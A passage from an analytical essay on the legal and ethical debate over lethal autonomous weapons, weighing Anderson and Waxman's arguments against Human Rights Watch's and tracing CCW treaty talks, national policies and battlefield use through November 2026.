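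Human Rights Watch also tried to give the moral objection legal force through the Martens Clause, which protects people where no treaty covers a case and appeals to "the principles of humanity" and public conscience. Schmitt and a co-author, Jeffrey Thurnher, considered the clause a safeguard for gaps in the law, which they thought were rare. Human Rights Watch answered that the clause applies because existing treaties cover autonomous weapons only in general terms. It argued that the clause should at least guide the interpretation of doubtful rules, and pointed out that experts had invoked it before states banned blinding lasers.

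Human Rights Watch cited two surveys as evidence of public conscience. In a 2013 American survey, 68 percent of those with an opinion opposed the move toward fully autonomous weapons. In a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, 56 percent opposed developing and using them. The second survey averaged fewer than 20 respondents per country, so it is weak evidence of world opinion. Human Rights Watch also drew too strong a conclusion from the precedent of blinding lasers. The Martens clause helped persuade states to write a new treaty, but this does not show that the weapon was already illegal.

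### Who would be responsible

Human Rights Watch argued that if an autonomous weapon unlawfully killed civilians, there would often be nobody to convict. A crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a machine does not have one. A commander who neither ordered nor foresaw the attack has not committed a crime directly. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors answer for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But a commander cannot anticipate everything an autonomous weapon might do, or punish it afterwards. The 2014 paper also quoted the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

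Suing for damages would not help much, because American law generally protects both the government and the contractors who build weapons to its specifications. A state could compensate victims without proof of fault, but Human Rights Watch replied that compensation alone does not assign blame.

This accountability gap is narrower than it first appears. Human Rights Watch accepted that a commander could be held responsible for intentionally using a weapon clearly unsuited to its surroundings. The difficult case is a weapon deployed in good faith that then attacks people any reasonable soldier would have recognized as civilians.

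Anderson and Waxman answered that prosecuting individuals is not the only or the main way to enforce the law of armed conflict. They argued that the law has its greatest effect when it binds each side as a whole through its planning and its rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire. Other states can then put pressure on a side that breaks the law. They saw no sense in giving up a real reduction in harm just to ensure that an individual could be blamed. Human Rights Watch replied that punishment deters crimes and gives victims justice, and that international law already requires states to prosecute war crimes.

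Anderson and Waxman had also suggested in 2013 that software might make scrutiny easier, since programmers' value judgments would be written in code instead of hidden in a soldier's mind. A year later, with Reisner, they conceded that it may be impossible to reconstruct how a complex system behaved, let alone why. They did not think this made autonomous weapons fundamentally different, because soldiers already use equipment whose inner workings they do not understand. But this difficulty undermines their argument about code and makes state responsibility harder to enforce, because a government could truthfully say it did not know why its weapon had fired.

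Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, argued that armed forces already divide responsibility among so many specialists that autonomy adds nothing truly new. A pilot depends on intelligence analysts and engineers he never meets. This describes modern war fairly, but it is a poor reason to divide responsibility further.

Human Rights Watch also weakened its own claim that the obstacles to accountability were "insurmountable". In 2014 it proposed that a treaty banning the weapons could make anyone who broke it responsible for whatever the weapon did. A treaty could assign responsibility for a permitted weapon in the same way, for example to the commander who sends it out. Commanders might find that unfair, but it would close much of the accountability gap.

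This dispute is partly empirical, and neither side offered evidence on whether pressure on states prevents as many crimes as the threat of prison. It is a moral question whether victims are owed an individual who can be found guilty, even if that means more deaths.

### Whether war would become too easy

The last objection was that leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers, and expect to kill fewer civilians, will go to war more readily. Anderson and Waxman rejected this objection most sharply. They wrote that withholding protection from soldiers and civilians to restrain politicians amounts to holding those people "as hostages". They added that critics had said the same of drones and high-altitude bombing, and that force is sometimes necessary to stop aggression or atrocities. In their view, law, diplomacy and the nature of the threat influence how often states fight much more than the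 choice of weapons does.

Anderson and Waxman's hostage argument fits badly with their answer to the moral objection, in which they judged weapons by results. The hostage argument relies instead on a principle against using people as a means, whatever the results. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war but doubled the number of wars, total civilian deaths would stay the same. Judged by results, the objection that these weapons make war easier therefore depends on how much easier they make it, an empirical question that neither side could answer.

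The hostage argument also does not answer the warning about dictators, whose soldiers can refuse orders. In a reply that Anderson and Waxman posted in 2012, Malinowski had written that autonomous weapons would give such rulers "an army that would never refuse an order, no matter how immoral". In that case, the ban would protect the civilians in danger. The 2017 chapter discussed only three objections and left out the one about going to war.

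### What Anderson and Waxman added and conceded

In 2013 Anderson and Waxman preferred informal norms and left any treaty for later. With Reisner they went further, writing that some kind of international instrument "is probably needed eventually". They wanted to advance it together with two other tiers of regulation.

At the international level, states would at least confirm that existing law and weapons reviews apply to autonomous weapons. They might also agree on what commanders must know before using one, or set a minimum standard for its sensors. The agreement could be a treaty or a manual like the one on cyber warfare, but with more direct participation by states. At the national level, each government would make its own rules and publish their general outline. At the third level, the arms industry and the armed forces would turn legal requirements into engineering tests and operating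 procedures.

The three also suggested that states might require every autonomous weapon to have a "kill switch" that lets a person override it. This is close to the requirement of "meaningful human control" that some critics wanted. The British group Article 36 promoted that phrase, and many participants discussed the requirement at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in May 2014. Yet Anderson and colleagues rejected it in the same article. They wanted rules that favored neither humans nor machines and were based only on which caused less harm. A compulsory override is hard to justify on that basis unless human intervention usually improves the result.

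In 2016 Anderson called meaningful human control either redundant or inconsistent with the law of armed conflict, under which, he said, the legality of weapons and methods depends on their effects. In 2017 he and Waxman added that the phrase was dangerously vague, because the United States would say that its weapons already complied, while campaigners would take it to exclude any truly autonomous weapon.

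The warning about vagueness is reasonable, but the claim about effects goes too far. The 2017 chapter itself explained that the law judges commanders on the information they had at the time and whether they acted reasonably and in good faith. So the law already covers how people decide to attack as well as what happens afterwards. A rule about human decisions would therefore depart less from existing law than Anderson and Waxman suggested, though this does not prove that a human must approve every attack.

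Anderson compared autonomous weapons with cyber weapons to argue that campaigners had their priorities wrong. Cyber weapons can copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control, and a small team can build one, whereas he expected autonomous weapons to need a strong industrial base and to stay on a particular battlefield. Governments were nevertheless more eager to regulate autonomous weapons, and he offered several explanations, which he admitted were only hypotheses. Countries without such weapons might want to restrain the few that could build them, and some European governments might just be following campaigners who happened to choose this cause.

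He also criticized classifying whole weapons as autonomous or not. A weapon might choose its own targets among incoming missiles but not among people, or do so in clear weather but not in a storm. Describing autonomy by function and circumstance is more useful than the Pentagon's definition, which he and Waxman had adopted. It also makes a partial ban easier to imagine, since states could prohibit a particular function, such as selecting people as targets, without prohibiting the whole weapon.

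Anderson wrote that even informal talks were premature "by many years" if they formed part of a treaty process, because states had no experience with real weapons on which to base useful rules. In 2014 he and his co-authors had described a "probably short-lived" opportunity to develop rules before armies fielded the weapons in large numbers. The two positions are compatible only if informal cooperation among states develops faster than the technology.

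By 2017 Anderson and Waxman accepted that good regulation "might well require an eventual treaty regime", most likely a new protocol to the CCW. Before that, they wanted the United States, its allies and other technologically advanced states to spend a long period comparing their practices, an approach they called "unapologetically state-centric". They declined to predict whether the talks in Geneva would produce a protocol, but thought an attempt to write one too quickly would very likely fail.

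## Treaty talks, national policies and use in war, 2014 to 2026

Twelve years after states first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva, they have no treaty and have not begun formally negotiating one. On 21 November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave themselves two more years to write a text, without deciding whether it will be binding. Anderson and Waxman predicted that a treaty would fail because states could not agree on a definition and because the countries most likely to build the weapons would not give them up. Events have supported the second reason much better than the first.

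### From informal meetings to a common text

The talks of 2014 to 2016 were informal meetings of experts. In 2016 the CCW's review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member, which has met each year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which did not require any state to give up a weapon. Two of the principles are that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Anderson and colleagues had asked for roughly this in 2014.

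After that, the group's instructions changed only slightly each time. In 2021 states told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which Stop Killer Robots considered shockingly inadequate after eight years of discussion. In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will monitors the talks, and its *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* dismissed this wording as an illusion of progress and argued that it would let governments that wanted the weapons delay forever.

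That judgment was partly wrong, because the group did produce the elements. A Dutch chair presented successive drafts from 2024, and on 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a final version by consensus, with the United States and Russia present. Under the text, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command and limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation. Where feasible, people should be able to stop or disable the weapon. States should also guard against biased data and automation bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

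Meanwhile, the CCW's annual meetings had almost stopped working. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers' participation, so delegates met informally. The following year's meeting, planned for three days, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

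### How many states want a treaty

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, so its votes show how states are divided in a way that the CCW's consensus rule does not. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents.

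Earlier resolutions had drawn similar majorities, with 161 states in favor in 2024 and 156 in 2025. But the United States has changed its vote since 2023, when it supported the first resolution on the subject, which mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report.

A vote for "an instrument" is not a vote for a treaty, because an instrument may be a set of voluntary guidelines. The narrower counts come from campaigners:

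| What the states supported | Number |
|---|---|
| A legally binding instrument, at any time since monitoring began | 130 |
| A legally binding instrument, counted midway through the November 2026 conference | 98 |
| Negotiations based on the experts' elements | 76, of which 70 are CCW members |

The first and last figures are from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. The middle figure is from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The CCW has 128 members, so if all 98 states belong to it, they make up about three quarters of its membership.

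Support for a treaty is lower among the states most active in the talks. Automated Decision Research identified 26 countries that spoke five or more times at the experts' session in March 2026. Thirteen of them favored a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Speaking often is only a rough sign of military interest, since the list includes Austria and Brazil as well as Russia and the United States. Still, as Anderson and Waxman expected, support for a treaty is wider overall than among the states whose participation would matter most.

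### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate was due to expire in 2026, so the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what would follow it. The conference had three proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty drafted within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version of that plan. The United States proposed a non-binding text.

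| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new CCW protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new CCW protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning in a dispute over observers' rights, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. It overran its Friday deadline and ended early Saturday morning.

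Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, and the official document does not name the objectors. But the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed to reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported. The United States objected more broadly, to any binding text. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also listed Israel among the opponents.

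Under the resulting mandate, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. They must consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. In 2028 they will report to the CCW's members and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Their first session begins on 1 March 2027.

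This is more than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement", while admitting that others might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Before the conference, the group had said states should reject anything less than a mandate for a protocol as a waste of resources. The recommendation on legal form also needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol again in 2028.

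The consensus rule explains why there are no treaty negotiations. With majority voting, the CCW would very probably have opened them in November. But a protocol binds only the states that join it, and no voting rule could have made the five opponents join. The rule's role in blocking negotiations therefore does not refute Anderson and Waxman's claim that a treaty would be widely accepted among states with little to give up.

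Supporters could also have left the CCW and concluded a treaty among themselves, as the campaign against landmines did in the 1990s, but so far they have not. One reason may be that many of them want the military powers to join, which concedes part of the objection. Japan, for example, said in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones and wanted every country with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 pointed out that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbors.

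That argument leaves out stigma. Human Rights Watch expected a treaty to stigmatize the weapons and so influence even states that did not join, but nobody can test that until a treaty exists. The blinding laser protocol, the campaign's favorite precedent, had 111 parties in May 2026, but it concerned a weapon that few military officers wanted.

### A definition after all

Anderson and Waxman were less accurate in predicting that states could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and so causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose both the specific target and the timing.

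Wittes's robot from the 2012 debate, which waits for a terrorist leader's family to move out of range, would have been only semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. It seems to be autonomous under the new description, which refers to timing, because the machine picks the moment to attack. The word "capable" means that South Korea's sentry robot also qualifies, if it has the reported automatic mode, even while a soldier is making the decisions. However, the description probably also covers some ship defenses that nobody wants to ban, since a gun that shoots down missiles by itself can also hit a crewed aircraft.

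The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has taken part in the talks. In its comments on the draft, it called the description "workable and principled" and warned states not to weaken it (ICRC, 2026).

However, the agreement is shallower than it looks. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari focuses on the phrase about components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, so that a military weather station would not count as part of a missile battery just because it supplied useful data. The chair said the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire. The combination can change from one attack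 to the next, so nobody could say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon.

This is close to Anderson and Waxman's 2012 warning that engineers would build the autonomous functions into the rest of the machine. It also complicates their own proposal. Few states review even their ordinary weapons, and Sari notes that sensors and software that are not themselves weapons might need a weapons review merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack.

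States also gave up fairly little by accepting a description that no prohibition yet depends on. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that negotiators usually settle definitions last. In these talks they reached a provisional definition first and have moved on to arguing about what the rules should be.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

In 2013, campaigners wanted to ban every fully autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross now support a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

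The Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons whose behavior users cannot predict, as well as those designed or used to attack people directly. ICRC (2026) proposed that other autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A farmhouse is not military by nature, although it becomes a lawful target if fighters use it as a base. Under this rule, a machine would never have to determine whether a farmhouse had become a target, which is one of the judgments critics thought machines could not make.

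The experts' elements contain neither prohibition. The Red Cross complained that the group had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law, and that the text no longer included a ban on unpredictable weapons, despite wide support for one.

A two-tier treaty would avoid several of Anderson and Waxman's objections. It would allow missile defenses that must act faster than people can react, and much of the research that might one day spare civilians. It also fits Anderson's preference for judging functions instead of whole weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 directive made a similar distinction by requiring senior approval for any autonomous weapon meant to kill people.

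The proposal still faces some of Anderson and Waxman's objections. Their scout robot, which protects peacekeepers from snipers, would be illegal once it fired at people on its own, even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Software that recognizes a tank is also similar to software that recognizes a man, so inspectors would have as much trouble with this ban as with the original one.

### What became of the American norms

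Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to publish its own standards, persuade allies to share them and hope that others would follow. The United States did publish standards, and it had partial success in persuading allies to share them.

The Defense Department issued a revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. It kept the review by senior officials and the central requirement of "appropriate" human judgment, which it still did not define. It added a working group to advise the reviewers and a reference to the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence. It also widened the exception for supervised weapons, which in 2012 had covered only the defense of manned bases and platforms, to include defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against equipment such as incoming drones. The change is sensible for a force that is buying many unmanned boats, but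 it also shows how easily a government can relax a standard that it alone controls, as Malinowski had warned.

In February 2023 the United States launched the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers all military uses of artificial intelligence. States that endorse it are expected to test their systems, take steps such as legal reviews, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states, most of them American allies and partners, had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

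The summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) at first drew wider support. At The Hague in 2023, the United States and China supported a general call to action, although the hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul the next year, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States was among those that did not.

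The norms therefore have the weakness that Anderson and Waxman attributed to a treaty. They attract the states that already agree with them, even though a voluntary declaration should be the easiest kind of agreement for a military power to sign. The proposal also relied on American leadership, which has become less dependable.

The United States, however, still supports the idea. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it told the CCW that a non-binding instrument would be best because states could revise it as technology and tactics changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used well, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Most of this closely resembles Anderson and Waxman's argument. They had also described norms as more adaptable, yet the American plan allowed three years for a first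 version and five for a report to the next review conference. The seven states wanted a draft treaty in one year, though they would then have needed more time for ratification.

Weapons reviews were supposed to put the norms into practice. Governments seldom publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have kept any unlawful autonomous weapon out of service.

### Autonomous weapons in use

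In 2016 Anderson called autonomous weapons hypothetical. By November 2026, according to ABC News, activists said that armies had in a few cases used drones capable of striking on their own. ABC News added that there had been no widespread rollout.

The most cited case is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any particular drone had chosen its own target or that anyone had died in such an attack.

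Ukraine offers far more evidence of automation in small steps. Both armies jam the radio links between pilots and drones, so manufacturers have added software that keeps a drone on course to its target after the link fails. Anderson and Waxman had described this pressure to automate in 2012. Usually, the pilot chooses a target on a screen and the drone flies the last stretch alone. Such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, and it probably also falls outside the Geneva description, because a person has decided what to hit and when.

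Some manufacturers also advertise drones that search for targets by themselves. These may differ only in software from drones whose targets a person chooses, much as Gubrud feared when he wrote of a trivial modification. Investigators can rarely tell from the wreckage or a video of the explosion whether a person or the software chose the target.

Public debate often confuses autonomous weapons with software that only recommends targets. The best-known example of such software is Lavender. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that the Israeli army used it in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, and that officers approved the strikes, sometimes after about 20 seconds. If that account is right, it is evidence that human approval can be weak, but Lavender did not attack anyone and was not an autonomous weapon. The director of Stop Killer Robots was referring to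 both when she said in November that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was on the battlefield.

Anderson and Waxman's most important claim, that autonomous weapons might spare civilians, remains untested. There appear to be no public data comparing the civilian harm caused by these weapons with that caused by weapons under human control. Simply counting civilian deaths would be misleading. If armies send self-guiding drones mainly to the front, where jamming is worst and most residents have fled, those drones will kill fewer civilians per strike than piloted drones over a town, regardless of whether the software or the pilots choose targets better.

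Human control has not reliably protected civilians either. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had used short-range drones to hunt civilians around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and classed the killings as crimes against humanity. The pilots could watch their victims on live video. Malinowski had wanted a person in the loop as an extra check, but in Kherson the people in the loop chose to kill civilians. An autonomous weapon would not have prevented this, since the same commanders could have programmed it to attack the same people.
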